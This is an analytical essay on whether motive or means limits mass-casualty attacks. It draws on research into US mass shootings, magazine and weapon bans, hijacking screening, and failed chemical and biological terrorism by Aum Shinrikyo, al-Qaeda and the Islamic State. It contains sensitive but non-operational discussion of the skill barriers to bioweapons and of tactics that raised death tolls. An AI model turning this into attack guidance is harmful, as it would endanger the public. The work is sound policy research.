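If researchers sort attacks by weapon, the mean death toll is the sum, over all weapons, of each weapon's share of attacks (s) multiplied by the mean deaths in attacks with it (m). A change in the mean between two periods then splits exactly into two parts:

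change in mean deaths = Σ (change in s) × (average m) + Σ (average s) × (change in m)

"Average" here means the average of the two periods. The first sum measures the shift between weapons, and the second measures the change in deaths among attacks with the same weapon.

Suppose that in an earlier period 80 percent of attacks use pistols and kill five people each, while 20 percent use rifles and kill ten each. The mean is six deaths per attack. In a later period, attackers use each weapon half the time. Pistol attacks now kill six and rifle attacks kill twelve, so the mean is nine. The shift to rifles accounts for 1.65 of the three additional deaths per attack, and deadlier attacks with the same weapons account for the other 1.35.

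Each figure mixes the effects of motive and means. Attackers may have moved to rifles because rifles became cheaper, or because more attackers wanted to kill many people. Rifle attacks may have become deadlier because attackers chose more crowded places, or because rifles improved.

The calculation also assumes that a rifle adds the same number of deaths whoever uses it. If the people who chose rifles in the earlier period would have killed eight people with a pistol, the rifle added only two deaths, and the other three came from their greater determination. To separate the effect of the weapon from the effect of motive, researchers need either a measure of motive that doesn't depend on the weapon or the death toll, or a change in access to weapons that was unrelated to motive.

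### Why American mass shootings became deadlier

Lankford and Silver (2020), in *Why Have Public Mass Shootings Become More Deadly?*, looked for direct evidence of motive. They started with a Washington Post list of 165 public mass shootings between 1966 and August 2019 that each killed at least four victims. The list leaves out gang conflicts, robberies and shootings confined to private homes. Before 2010, 16 of 109 shootings (about 15 percent) killed eight or more people. From 2010 onwards, 18 of 56 (32 percent) did. Mean deaths per shooting rose from 6.2 to 9.1, although emergency medicine and police training had improved.

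The median stayed at five. Shootings with fewer than eight deaths averaged about five in both periods (calculated from these figures), so the whole rise in the mean came from the deadliest attacks. This counts somewhat against an explanation based only on access, since more powerful guns should have made ordinary attacks deadlier too. But they would also have pushed more small attacks over the four-death threshold, which would hold the median down. Death tolls are also heavy-tailed, and without the shootings in Las Vegas (58 deaths) and Orlando (49), the later mean would be about 7.5.

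Lankford and Silver then examined the 34 deadliest cases. They counted evidence that an attacker sought fame or attention as explicit if he admitted the motive, contacted the media or made statements meant for a wide audience, before or during the attack. Circumstantial evidence included attacking to publicise an ideological cause. They counted an attacker as influenced by an earlier one only if he had cited, mentioned or studied him.

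| Shootings with eight or more deaths | 1966–2009 (16 cases) | 2010–2019 (18 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean deaths | 13.1 | 18.0 |
| Attacker under 30 | 25% | 67% |
| Explicit evidence of seeking fame or attention | 25% | 56% |
| Explicit or circumstantial evidence | 44% | 78% |
| Influenced by a specific earlier attacker | 25% | 50% |
| Planned for more than a year | 38% | 50% |
| Strategy to increase deaths | 31% | 61% |
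| Semi-automatic rifle or assault weapon | 31% | 56% |
| Several firearms | 81% | 78% |

On this account, more Americans became willing to do anything for fame, and heavy coverage of earlier killers showed that a high death toll would bring it. Attackers with this motive planned for longer, worked out how to kill more people and sought more powerful weapons. Wider sale of those weapons made them easier to get. American factories made under 1 million rifles in 1986 and more than 4 million in 2016. By then, AR-15-style rifles accounted for over 60 percent of rifle sales.

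The samples are very small. If nothing had changed, chance alone would still produce a difference as large as the one in explicit fame-seeking about one time in eleven, and a difference as large as the one in rifles nearly one time in five. All 34 cases also had high death tolls, so comparing them cannot show whether fame-seekers kill more people than other shooters. But an earlier study by Lankford found that between 1966 and 2015, fame-seeking shooters killed on average more than twice as many people as shooters not known to have that motive.

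Later data do not suggest a lasting decline. In *Public Mass Shootings*, Lundberg, Fox and colleagues (2024) counted shootings up to 2022 and found that the five-year average peaked at 6.8 a year in 2019. There were then no shootings for 300 days from March 2020, but by 2022 the rate had returned to its earlier level. At 6.8 a year, the chance of a gap that long is under 1 percent. Lundberg and colleagues attribute it largely to pandemic restrictions, which emptied the places where shooters find crowds. The wish to kill presumably persisted through those ten months. In 2022 a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and RAND's *Addressing Gun Violence in America* (2023) records 18 deaths in a shooting in Lewiston, Maine, the following year.

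### Does motive determine the choice of weapon?

If motive drives both planning and the choice of weapon, preparations that were always possible should also have become more common. The evidence is mixed. The use of strategies to increase deaths nearly doubled, and most of these strategies, such as choosing a crowded building or blocking its exits, needed no new weapon. Planning for more than a year increased only slightly. The share of attackers with several firearms did not increase, although Americans have long been able to buy more than one gun. That share was already 81 percent, which left little room for a rise. However, the only weapon measure that increased was the use of rifles, which had become easier to get.

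Lankford and Silver point out that attacks became deadlier even among shooters with the same kind of weapon, such as assault weapons. *The Effect of Large-Capacity Magazine Bans on High-Fatality Mass Shootings, 1990–2017* (Klarevas, Conner and Hemenway, 2019) lists 69 shootings with at least six victims killed, including some in private homes. The decomposition can be applied to the 60 cases in which Klarevas and colleagues could tell whether the attacker used a large-capacity magazine, meaning a detachable one that holds more than ten bullets. The figures below divide those cases at 2010.

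| | 1990–2009 | 2010–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Shootings with large-capacity magazines | 25 | 19 |
| Mean deaths in those shootings | 9.6 | 14.7 |
| Shootings without them | 11 | 5 |
| Mean deaths in those shootings | 6.9 | 8.0 |
| Mean deaths in all 60 cases | 8.8 | 13.3 |

Wider use of large magazines accounts for about 0.5 of the rise of 4.5 deaths. The other 4.0, the "within type" change, came from deadlier attacks with the same class of magazine. This is weaker evidence for motive than it seems, because the total rise is only 0.8 without Las Vegas and Orlando. The "within type" change can also combine the effects of motive and means. The Las Vegas gunman searched online for large outdoor concert venues, which suggests that he wanted many victims, but he also used a bump stock, a device that makes a semi-automatic rifle fire faster.

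Planning is just as hard to separate from equipment. Capellan and Jiao (2019), in *Deconstructing Mass Public Shootings*, found that attackers who planned extensively killed an average of eight people, compared with two or three for the rest. But their scale counts bringing several guns and tactical gear as planning, so being well armed itself raises an attacker's score.

In *Beyond Intent*, the criminologist Brent Klein describes a study that measured intent and weapon power separately in American school shootings where someone was hurt. He and his colleagues inferred intent from what shooters did, including whether they had planned the shooting and whether someone had provoked them. They measured power by features such as the size and speed of the bullet. Premeditated, unprovoked decisions to kill made a death 18 percent more likely, and more powerful guns made one 22 percent more likely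 even after the researchers allowed for intent. The probability of a death rose from about 39 percent with weaker intent and a weak gun to 77 percent with stronger intent and a powerful one. The 18 and 22 percent increases may be percentage points, since adding them to 39 gives 79, which is close to 77.

About 80 percent of these shooters got their guns through family, friends or informal markets. Klein takes this as a sign that they often used whatever gun was available instead of choosing the deadliest. If so, the power of the gun depended less on motive than it does among people who plan a massacre and buy guns for it. The results support a real effect of the weapon, but only on whether anyone died, and most school shootings are not mass shootings.

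### Large-capacity magazines

Across the whole period, shootings with large-capacity magazines killed an average of 11.8 people, compared with 7.3 for other shootings. Klarevas and colleagues suspect this is both because people who want to kill many victims choose these magazines and because the magazines make it easier to do so. A shooter who reloads less often gives people fewer chances to flee or fight back, and can hit the same victim more than once.

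Bans on large magazines help to separate motive from means, because they change access without directly changing what anyone wants. Klarevas and colleagues compared states and years with a ban, including the national one from 1994 to 2004, with those without. Shootings with large magazines occurred at a rate of 8.1 per billion people per year where there was no ban and 2.5 where there was one. The rate of shootings without large magazines was 1.9 where there was no ban and 2.0 where there was one. If determined killers had switched to smaller magazines, this last rate should have been clearly higher.

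The lower total does not prove that bans deterred anyone. The dataset includes only shootings with at least six deaths, so it leaves out an attacker who kills five people instead of seven. Shootings with large magazines killed an average of 12.6 people where there was no ban and 9.2 where there was one. Both groups involved large magazines, so their presence alone can't explain the gap. Most of the gap disappears when the Las Vegas and Orlando shootings are excluded.

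Klarevas and colleagues also ran regressions that controlled for ten other characteristics of each state, stable differences between states and the rising trend. Bans were still associated with fewer shootings and fewer deaths. But the coefficient for deaths implies a reduction of about 97 percent, far more than the two-thirds difference in the raw rates. They warn that they may have overestimated the effect because there were so few events.

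Gary Kleck, in *Large-Capacity Magazines and the Casualty Counts in Mass Shootings*, doubts that forcing attackers to reload more often would reduce casualties. He examined news accounts of 23 shootings between 1994 and 2013 in which attackers had large magazines and killed or wounded more than six people. Bystanders may have stopped the shooter as he tried to reload in only one of them. This is a fair objection to the idea that crowds overpower gunmen, but it is weaker evidence about how many people escape during a pause. Since every attacker in the sample had large magazines, it also cannot show how often bystanders would intervene if shooters had to reload more often.

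Some gun laws seem to affect how often mass shootings happen, and others how many victims they have. According to the Rockefeller Institute (2021), permit requirements show promise in reducing the rate of mass public shootings, and magazine bans in reducing the number of victims. This would be expected if permits keep some people from getting a gun, while magazine limits make those who have one less deadly. Webster, McCourt and colleagues, in *Evidence concerning the regulation of firearms design, sale, and carrying*, associate both handgun licensing and magazine bans with fewer fatal mass shootings between 1984 and 2017. RAND's research review, *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023), rates the evidence that magazine bans reduce mass shootings and deaths as "limited".

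### The federal ban of 1994 to 2004

For ten years from September 1994, federal law banned the manufacture and sale of new large-capacity magazines and of certain semi-automatic guns with military-style features. Owners could keep those they already had. Lundberg and colleagues counted 55 public mass shootings in the 29 years before the ban, 34 in the ten years they treat as covered by it, and 95 in the 18 years afterwards.

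The yearly average was higher during the ban (3.4 shootings) than before it (1.9), so the case that the ban had an effect depends on the trend. The five-year average rose by 0.10 shootings a year before the ban, fell by 0.06 a year during it and rose by 0.20 a year afterwards. By extending these trends, Lundberg and colleagues estimate that the ban prevented five shootings, and that keeping it until 2022 would have prevented up to 38 more.

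The second estimate assumes that a line fitted to ten years would have continued for another 18, and the margin of error grows with each projected year. Neighbouring five-year averages also share four of their five years, so the data contain much less independent information than 53 separate points would. The model also leaves out gun sales and online media, which both grew over the same period.

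Shootings that involved an assault weapon or large magazine became less frequent during the ban, while those without either stayed roughly level. Lundberg and colleagues conclude that people who could not get these weapons did not use others instead. They suggest that some shooters want to look like soldiers or copy a famous attack, so the weapon is part of what they want. If so, restricting the weapon also makes the attack less attractive, and the effect of the restriction cannot be attributed to reduced capability alone.

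NRA-ILA (2026), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, takes the opposite view of motive, quoting a professor's 2012 claim that mass killers find the means whatever the law says. It also cites RAND's finding that the evidence on assault weapon bans is inconclusive. But as RAND's *The Gun Laws That Work, and the Gun Laws That Don't* (2022) explains, a result that is not statistically significant usually means the study was too weak to detect an effect, not that there was none.

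### Metal detectors and substitution

Universal passenger screening, which began in the United States in January 1973, restricted the opportunity to hijack planes rather than access to weapons in general. Metal detectors had no obvious effect on anyone's grievances, so a sudden fall in hijackings after screening began would suggest that would-be hijackers had lost the means rather than the motive.

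Enders and Sandler's 1993 finding about metal detectors comes from quarterly counts of transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988. Their method, vector autoregression, predicts each kind of attack from the recent history of all kinds, so it can show one rising as another falls. As hijackings fell, kidnappings, other hostage-taking and assassinations increased. Some attackers evidently still wanted to act and turned to methods that did not require getting a gun past a detector.

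Substitution, in which attackers switch to another method, can cancel the benefit of a control that stops every attack it targets. Suppose screening stops 20 hijackings that would have killed ten people in total. If five of the would-be hijackers turn to assassination and kill one person each, screening saves five lives. If all 20 do so, ten more people die than would have died without screening.

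Motive did not stay entirely constant, however. Cuba had been the favourite destination of American hijackers, but in February 1973 it and the United States agreed to prosecute or return them. People who only wanted to get to Cuba then had less reason to hijack a plane. The timing of the agreement makes it hard to say how much of the fall in hijackings was due to the machines.

### Australia's 1996 law

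After a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur, Tasmania, in April 1996, Australia banned semi-automatic rifles for most owners, bought back the newly banned guns and tightened licensing. Two studies of the period from 1979 to 2013 found 13 shootings with at least five deaths before the law and none after it. If each of the 13 had been equally likely to fall in either half of the period, the chance of all 13 falling in the first half would be about one in 8,000. This figure overstates the evidence if some shootings inspired others. Governments also tend to act after an unusually bad run of attacks, when some decline is likely anyway.

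*A critical Response to “How firearm legislation impacts firearm mortality”* disputes that the law caused the change. It classes six of the 13 as spree shootings that an attacker could have carried out with any gun, and says that five of the other seven involved guns that the law did not ban. On that count, the ban on particular weapons could have prevented at most two of the 13. This does not explain why shootings like the other 11 stopped. Licensing and the buyback might have contributed, since they affected who had guns as well as which guns they had. Chance or a change in motive might also have contributed.

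The same paper counts four more mass shootings in Australia after those studies ended, and the Bondi Beach attack followed in 2025, so the law did not make such attacks impossible. Evidence from other countries is weaker still. In Britain, the paper finds five shootings with four or more victims in the 37 years before a ban on semi-automatic rifles and four in the 36 years after. It dates the ban to 1986, but Parliament passed it in 1988, after the Hungerford massacre of 1987. If Hungerford was counted as coming after the ban, the corrected figures would be six before and three after. Either way, there are too few shootings to show whether the ban had an effect. *Mass homicide by firearm in Canada* found a gradual decline between 1974 and 2020, but no detectable fall in deaths linked to particular gun laws.

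### Weapons that need skill as well as purchase

These controls all applied to things that people could use almost as soon as they had them. Capellan and Jiao found that 80 percent of mass public shooters already had access to a gun, so a magazine limit mainly affects how many people are killed per attack by someone already able to kill. When a weapon takes months to master, the main obstacle is learning to use it, and that determines whether an attack is possible at all. The magazine studies support the claim that means matter when motive is roughly constant, but they can't be used to estimate how large the effect of a skill barrier would be.

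The federal ban worked slowly because millions of older guns and magazines stayed in circulation. Knowledge is even harder to remove from circulation, since a government can buy back rifles but not skills. Restricting information is therefore more likely to help before it spreads than afterwards. Controls on materials and equipment, like controls on guns, can still help after that, because a seller can refuse a buyer who has the skill.

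The lesson from metal detectors probably carries over best, because it depends on whether attackers have alternatives, not on how they acquired the first method. Someone who fails to master a difficult weapon can still buy a gun. Lankford and Silver report that between 11 September 2001 and August 2019, 23 public mass shootings in the United States killed eight or more people, but no bombing or hijacking did, despite dozens of attempts. The fact that successful attacks with difficult weapons are rare is therefore poor evidence that few people want to cause mass death. A switch to guns may still save lives if the difficult weapon could have killed far more people.

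Australia's law made guns harder to get for both impulsive and determined people. A weapon that takes long preparation already excludes impulsive people, so any further barrier has to stop people who are willing to persist. In the American data, the fifth of shooters who planned most extensively caused roughly 45 percent of the deaths. The Australian counts do not show whether the law stopped people like them or only less committed people. Yanez (2024), in *Understanding the Unthinkable*, found that mass shooters resemble violent extremists more than they resemble people who kill a single victim. This is some reason to apply findings about mass shooters' motives to terrorists, but it is not evidence that the two groups would put in the same effort.

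The number of people willing to attempt an attack depends partly on how difficult it is. Suppose 100 people want to cause mass death, but only two would spend two years learning how, while 30 would spend two weeks. If a new tool cuts the learning time from two years to two weeks, the number who try rises from two to 30, although nobody's wish to kill has changed. A researcher who counted only attempts would see a fifteenfold increase and might attribute it to stronger motives.

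## What limited chemical and biological attacks

Shooting into a crowd takes little training, but chemical and biological weapons usually require more, including some skills that money alone can't buy. For each major case, the table lists the attackers' aim, their means and the most likely reason they did not kill more people.

| Case | Did they want mass death? | Did they have the means? | What limited the deaths |
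|---|---|---|---|
| Rajneeshees, Oregon, 1984 | No, they wanted people to fall ill | Yes, for that purpose | Their own aim |
| Aum Shinrikyo, biological weapons, 1990–1993 | Yes | Money and staff, but too little skill | They never produced a harmful agent |
| Aum Shinrikyo, sarin, 1994–1995 | Yes | In part | A crude weapon, then arrests |
| Al-Qaeda, around 2001 | Yes | No | Lack of materials and expertise, and a cheaper method that worked |
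| Anthrax letters, United States, 2001 | Unclear | Yes, if the FBI identified the right man | Probably the choice of targets |
| Al-Qaeda in Iraq, chlorine, 2006–2007 | Yes | A common chemical, but no effective weapon | Ineffective bombs, and raids on the bomb-makers |
| Islamic State, chlorine and mustard agent, 2014–2017 | Yes | Territory, money and recruits, but only crude weapons | Poor quality |
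| Ricin plots, 2003, 2018 and 2025 | Unclear | No | Lack of skill, and arrests |

The clearest case of motive limiting an attack is that of the Rajneeshees, a religious commune in Oregon. In 1984 members contaminated restaurant salad bars with salmonella to keep local people from voting in a county election. About 750 people fell ill and nobody died. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) mention the poisoning as an example of how basic non-state groups' use of biological weapons has been. But the attack was sophisticated enough for the commune's purpose, so the absence of deaths is weak evidence of what its members could have done.

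### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo wanted to cause mass death, and it had years and a fortune with which to try. The most detailed account of its weapons is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), a study led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary. According to CNAS (2011), the Washington think tank that published the study, the researchers interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the sect, some of whom were on death row. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, summarises what the former leaders revealed about the biological programme, which Japanese investigators had largely neglected because it had not hurt anyone.

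Aum began as a Tokyo yoga studio in the mid-1980s. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, first taught that he and his followers could avert a coming apocalypse, then that only they would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about. In 1989 the sect killed a member who tried to leave, and later that year it killed a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and baby son. In 1990 it spent millions of dollars campaigning for parliament and won hardly any votes. Bleek thinks this humiliation changed the sect's aim from surviving the apocalypse to starting it. Aum therefore wanted to cause mass death before it had any weapon capable of doing so.

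The sect had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and controlled about two dozen properties there. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) cites inflation-adjusted estimates that Aum was worth between $0.5 billion and $2 billion and spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction. The head of the biological programme had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had gone on to doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a doctor. Roughly a dozen people in Asahara's inner circle carried out the attacks, while ordinary members staffed the production sites, probably often without knowing what they were making.

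In 1990 Aum tried to make botulinum toxin and sprayed large volumes of the product near two US naval bases, Narita airport, the Japanese parliament and the Imperial Palace. The spraying apparently harmed nobody, and the police did not notice it. The product had also failed to harm mice in the sect's earlier tests. That autumn the police arrested three leaders for fraud over a land purchase. Aum took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled its weapons facilities, which interrupted the programme for more than a year.

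The sect started again in 1992, this time with anthrax. The following year it released the bacteria from the roof of one of its buildings in a residential area. Neighbours complained of the smell and the police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack in 1995. The bacteria belonged to a vaccine strain, and members who accidentally breathed them in reported no ill effects. Aum also made another failed attempt with botulinum toxin in 1993.

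Aum Shinrikyo's chemical programme, which ran alongside its biological one and eventually replaced it, did kill people. Zanders (2016), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, describes three attacks with the nerve agent sarin. In March 1994 members tried to assassinate the leader of a rival sect, but their equipment malfunctioned and contaminated them instead. In June they killed seven people in the town of Matsumoto. On 20 March 1995 they released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,500.

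Aum's two deadly sarin attacks killed 20 people in total, fewer than half as many as the Orlando gunman killed. The sect had bought AK-47 rifles and the equipment to make its own, so it could probably have killed more people with guns. By an inflation-adjusted estimate that Righetti also cites, al-Qaeda spent about $900,000 on the September 11 attacks, which killed nearly 3,000 people. Aum wanted an apocalypse, but its fascination with exotic weapons may well have saved lives. Asahara came to suspect that American officials had exaggerated the danger of biological weapons to lure groups like his into wasting their time.

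### Why money did not buy skill

At the launch of the CNAS study, Danzig explained why Aum did better with chemistry than with biology. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes him as saying that biological work needs "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab". A properly trained chemist, by contrast, can follow a recipe. Aum's chief biologist had an advanced education, but he had trained on viruses and lacked the tacit knowledge of how to grow bacteria.

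Lentzos and colleagues attribute the difference to living organisms, which evolve and react to how people handle them, whereas nuclear weapons use materials with predictable physical properties. Developers of biological weapons have to solve unexpected problems by trial and error, so Lentzos and colleagues consider skill a greater barrier than materials. They add that more states and terrorist groups would have succeeded if biological weapons were easy to develop.

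Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, whose book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) is one of Righetti's main sources on tacit knowledge, argues that much of this skill belongs to organisations rather than individuals. People learn it from colleagues over long periods, in teams that can discuss their mistakes. This is hard in a secret programme, where information has to be restricted and members can't openly ask outsiders for help. She estimates that South Africa spent about $30 million on biological weapons, Iraq $80 million and the Soviet Union $35 billion. Aum's $60 million was comparable to the budgets of the smaller state programmes, though it also had to pay for chemical weapons.

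Aum was badly organised for this kind of learning. The programme stopped and restarted, and Bleek thinks Asahara's whims explain the restart in 1992 better than any outside event. Members also spent time on plasma guns, giant mirrors in space and an archive in Serbia where they hoped to learn how to cause earthquakes. Above all, the sect ignored evidence of failure, and released a product that its own tests had shown to be harmless.

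Bleek calls the biological failure overdetermined, meaning that any one of several problems would have been enough to cause it. He thinks Aum probably never had a dangerous strain of either organism, and that it would have struggled to produce and spread one if it had.

If an attack requires five steps and a group has an even chance of completing each, the attack will succeed about 3 percent of the time. Help that makes one step certain raises this to only about 6 percent, while help that makes three certain raises it to 25 percent. In ten independent attempts, a group with a 3 percent chance each time would have a better than one in four chance of succeeding at least once. Aum's attempts were not independent, because a missing skill that spoils the first attempt will also spoil the tenth unless somebody notices and corrects it. Repeated attempts therefore improved Aum's chances much less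 than their number suggests.

But Aum is an unusual case, and Bleek blames its failure as much on bungling as on the difficulty of the task. A more disciplined group might do better. Righetti also reports the objection that many examples in the literature on tacit knowledge come from the 1980s and 1990s, and that laboratory methods have since become simpler. The experts he interviewed disagreed strongly about how much this matters. Danzig and his co-authors compare the threat from such groups to Russian roulette, where most chambers are empty but some are loaded.

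### Al-Qaeda and the Islamic State

Al-Qaeda's leaders wanted the deadliest weapons but seem to have had none. In CTC Sentinel, Peter Bergen describes a meeting before September 11 between Osama bin Laden and Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, a nuclear scientist whom Pakistan had dismissed for his militant views. Bin Laden claimed to have material for a nuclear bomb. Bergen thinks this was almost certainly false and that al-Qaeda had probably bought radioactive waste. In November 2001 bin Laden told a journalist that he had chemical and nuclear weapons as a deterrent, and in 2003 a Saudi cleric issued a religious ruling approving their use against American civilians.

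Its branch in Iraq did obtain a toxic chemical, chlorine, which is widely available in the Middle East because people use it to treat water. Between late 2006 and mid-2007, the group added chlorine to a series of bombs. Charles Faddis, who ran the CIA's operations against the bombers, told Bergen that the explosions killed people but the chlorine killed nobody. American forces were also securing chlorine supplies and killing or capturing the bomb makers. The attackers might have improved with more time, so their failure can't be attributed only to the difficulty of using chlorine as a weapon.

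The Islamic State had far greater resources. At its height it had about 30,000 fighters, ruled more people than live in New York City and could tax them at will. It used chlorine bombs dozens of times, and between 2015 and 2017 it produced mustard agent, a chemical weapon from the First World War, but only at fairly low concentrations. Bergen concludes that its chemical weapons were not much more sophisticated than those of its predecessor in Iraq. Binder sees insurgents in general using more sophisticated chemicals, in more sophisticated ways, over the past 40 years. The two views are compatible, since a group can progress from chlorine to mustard agent without killing many more people.

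Neither group seems to have put much effort into contagious diseases. According to Righetti, both directed their scientists towards chemical weapons and anthrax, which does not spread from person to person. An epidemic might have killed many of the people they claimed to defend, so their motives, rather than a lack of skill, may have kept them from pursuing the most dangerous option. Binder finds that insurgents have shown only slight, exploratory interest in biological weapons. He attributes this to their limited technical resources, but adds that they may also have thought such weapons would be of little use.

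Individual sympathisers have more often tried to make ricin, a poison from castor beans. Bergen lists three cases: Kamel Bourgass in Britain in 2003, a Tunisian man in Cologne in 2018 and a doctor arrested in the Indian state of Gujarat in 2025. None of them used the poison on anyone. Bergen says that terrorists' ricin weapons have almost always failed because using them effectively takes real expertise. A state intelligence service almost certainly carried out the most famous ricin killing, that of the Bulgarian defector Georgi Markov in London in 1978.

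Some plotters treated chemical and biological weapons as one option among several. Binder describes a British couple who planned to use ricin in 2016 and then turned to a bomb. In Sydney in 2017, an Islamic State cell abandoned a chemical attack, tried and failed to get a bomb onto an aircraft, and then went back to chemicals before the authorities stopped it.

### The anthrax letters

Unlike Aum, Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI held solely responsible for the anthrax letters of 2001, had spent his career working with biological weapons agents and had access to a secure government laboratory. Bleek counts Aum's programme and the letters as the only two known attempts by non-state attackers to make and spread anthrax or any airborne biological weapon. Only the letters reached their victims, and if the FBI was right, an insider sent them. This fits Binder's finding that sophisticated biological plots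 are extremely rare and limited to criminals with inside access.

The anthrax letters killed five people and the Orlando gunman killed 49, but Bergen's comparison is weak evidence about the limits of biological weapons, because a sender who chose individual targets may not have wanted to kill a crowd. No well-documented case of bioterrorism involves an attacker with both the skill to cause mass death and a clear desire to do so. Aum wanted mass death but lacked the skill, and although Ivins apparently had the skill, it is unclear whether he wanted to kill many people.

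### Counting the attempts

Righetti takes his counts from START's database at the University of Maryland. The version he used lists 581 attempts by terrorists to obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, of which 263 (45 percent) succeeded. For biological agents, 26 of 130 attempts (20 percent) succeeded. Individuals who sought biological agents succeeded at a similar rate, in 10 of 48 attempts.

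These figures probably count weapons that people used rather than weapons they obtained. According to War on the Rocks, START separates plots, possession and attacks, and an attack presumes that the attacker has already acquired the agent. At least as many people should therefore have obtained a weapon as used one. But Righetti's 263 successes are fewer than the 284 attacks and attempted attacks in Binder's summary, and his 26 biological successes are close to Binder's 28 biological attacks. In an earlier edition of the database, the distinction makes a modest difference. Of 88 events in the United States between 1990 and 2013, 47 were attacks and six involved possession without an attack, so perpetrators used an agent in 53 percent of cases and obtained one in 60 percent.

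Many of the recorded attackers also had modest aims. All 22 events in Binder's anti-abortion category reached the attack stage, compared with 35 percent of Islamist events and 9 percent of right-wing ones. People who attack abortion clinics with chemicals have typically used a foul-smelling liquid to force the building to close. Attacks like these succeed more often than attempts to kill hundreds of people, so the overall success rate is a poor measure of the ability to cause mass death.

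Of the attacks with a known death toll, about 25 percent killed at least one person. That is about the same as the share for all terrorist attacks in Europe (25 percent) and higher than the share in the United States (11 percent), both of which Righetti takes from the Global Terrorism Database. The attacks caused 546 known deaths, or about 16 a year. Chemicals featured in 83.5 percent of the attacks and biological agents in 9.9 percent. Since 2011, every recorded biological attack has used a toxin rather than a living organism.

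W. Seth Carus, who studied twentieth-century bioterrorism, found a higher success rate. By Righetti's count, Carus identified 14 cases of terrorists interested in biological weapons, and in eight of them the terrorists acquired one. Righetti thinks that rate, 57 percent, is too high, and 14 cases are too few for a precise estimate. He also cites Tin and colleagues (2022) to support the claims that bioterrorism is rare and that terrorists have never successfully used an infectious pathogen. The second claim can only refer to pathogens that can cause an epidemic, because the Rajneeshees successfully used salmonella, which is infectious.

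Binder finds three main surges in chemical and biological attacks, excluding a single year of unusual reports from China: one from Aum in the early 1990s, one from al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007 and one from the Islamic State between 2014 and 2017. Recorded events have generally declined since about 2000, and no year since 2017 has had more than ten. Since 2021 all the recorded attacks have been in Ukraine and Russia. Attacks thus rose and fell with a few determined organisations. If the general spread of scientific knowledge were the main cause, they should have become more common as that knowledge moved online. Better policing may have hidden some effect of wider knowledge, since Binder thinks that changes in the number of foiled and abandoned plots reflect stronger enforcement.

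### Attempts that nobody recorded

Aum's biological attacks show how easily failures can go unnoticed. The sect sprayed the biological material it had produced around Tokyo in 1990, and the authorities learned of this only after the subway attack five years later. If Aum had disbanded in 1994, there might be no public record of the most extensive biological weapons programme that any non-state group is known to have run.

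START uses only public sources, so it misses plots that the police keep secret and plans that people quietly drop. Righetti notes that American state and local police have no duty to report ideologically motivated crimes that they prevent. He counts about eight public ricin incidents in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year, but some experts told him that more than ten people a year intend to use ricin, over 30 times the public count. Binder suspects that some people who carried out ordinary bombings and shootings had first looked into chemical or biological weapons, and the record of the later attack would not show this.

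A successful attack can also go unrecognized. Health officials at first blamed the Oregon outbreak on restaurant workers' poor hygiene, and the attack was discovered only the following year. But deaths and injuries usually attract investigators, so failures are much more likely than successes to go unrecorded.

Unrecorded failures make the technical barrier to an attack look lower, and the motive for one look rarer, than they really are. If another 130 attempts had taken place in secret and failed, in addition to the 130 recorded attempts involving biological agents, the success rate would be 10 percent instead of 20, and twice as many people would have wanted such a weapon.

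### Was it ability or motive?

The case for capability as the main limit rests on the groups that tried hardest. Aum had scientists and money, and the Islamic State had a territory to work in, yet neither built a weapon that could kill thousands. Al-Qaeda showed it was willing to kill on that scale but had to use aircraft. Bergen argues that terrorists did not deploy true weapons of mass destruction in the past because "the barriers to entry were so high".

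One argument that motive limited chemical and biological attacks is that few people tried them. START records about 17 events a year worldwide, including plots that came to nothing, while terrorists carry out thousands of ordinary attacks. In Righetti's summary of the usual reasons, most terrorists want attention or political concessions more than the highest possible death toll, and those who do want to kill many people can use guns and bombs, which are much less likely to fail. However, some doomsday sects and people who regard humanity itself as the problem might want an epidemic, and a lone attacker has fewer friends and allies whom an epidemic could harm.

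The small number of attempts could mean that few people wanted to carry out such attacks, or that some wanted to but did not try because they expected to fail. The failures of Aum and the Islamic State also do not show what a typical extremist would do with a weapon that was easier to make or use.

The answer also depends on the number of deaths. In START's records of individuals, 12 people carried out chemical or biological attacks that killed at least five, killing 203 people in total. All 12 had criminal rather than ideological motives, and Binder could establish that only one had an advanced education. An ordinary person can therefore kill a dozen others with a poison, so terrorists' aims and their preference for other weapons must explain much of why they rarely carry out such attacks. Nobody outside a government has killed thousands with a chemical or biological weapon, including the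 one well-funded group that spent years trying. Lack of skill is the more convincing explanation for the absence of attacks on that scale.

Bergen criticises the Bush administration for exaggerating the threat after September 11, but he thinks AI and synthetic biology will probably overcome the barriers and allow terrorists to create pathogens that earlier militants could not. He finds the new warnings more credible because they come from leaders of the AI industry rather than politicians. These leaders know their technology, but their warnings are about what it makes possible, not how many people want to use it for attacks.

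He also argues that terrorists are often educated enough to use such tools. In 2006 he and Swati Pandey examined 79 jihadists responsible for five major attacks. More than half had attended university, and more than half of those had studied scientific or technical subjects, most often engineering. A study reported by Maryland Today found no evidence that education affects whether extremists pursue these weapons. Education might make them more capable, but engineering degrees don't teach people to grow bacteria, and even Aum's virologist could not do it well.

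## Whether those who want mass death are able to cause it

Neither Aum Shinrikyo nor Bruce Ivins is known to have had both the skill to cause mass death and a clear wish to do so, and some writers think the two rarely occur together. Mastering a difficult weapon takes years of training, and people who complete it tend to have steady habits, good careers and a lot to lose. If these writers are right, the people most able to kill thousands are among the least likely to try, and a technology that made the training unnecessary would remove an important protection.

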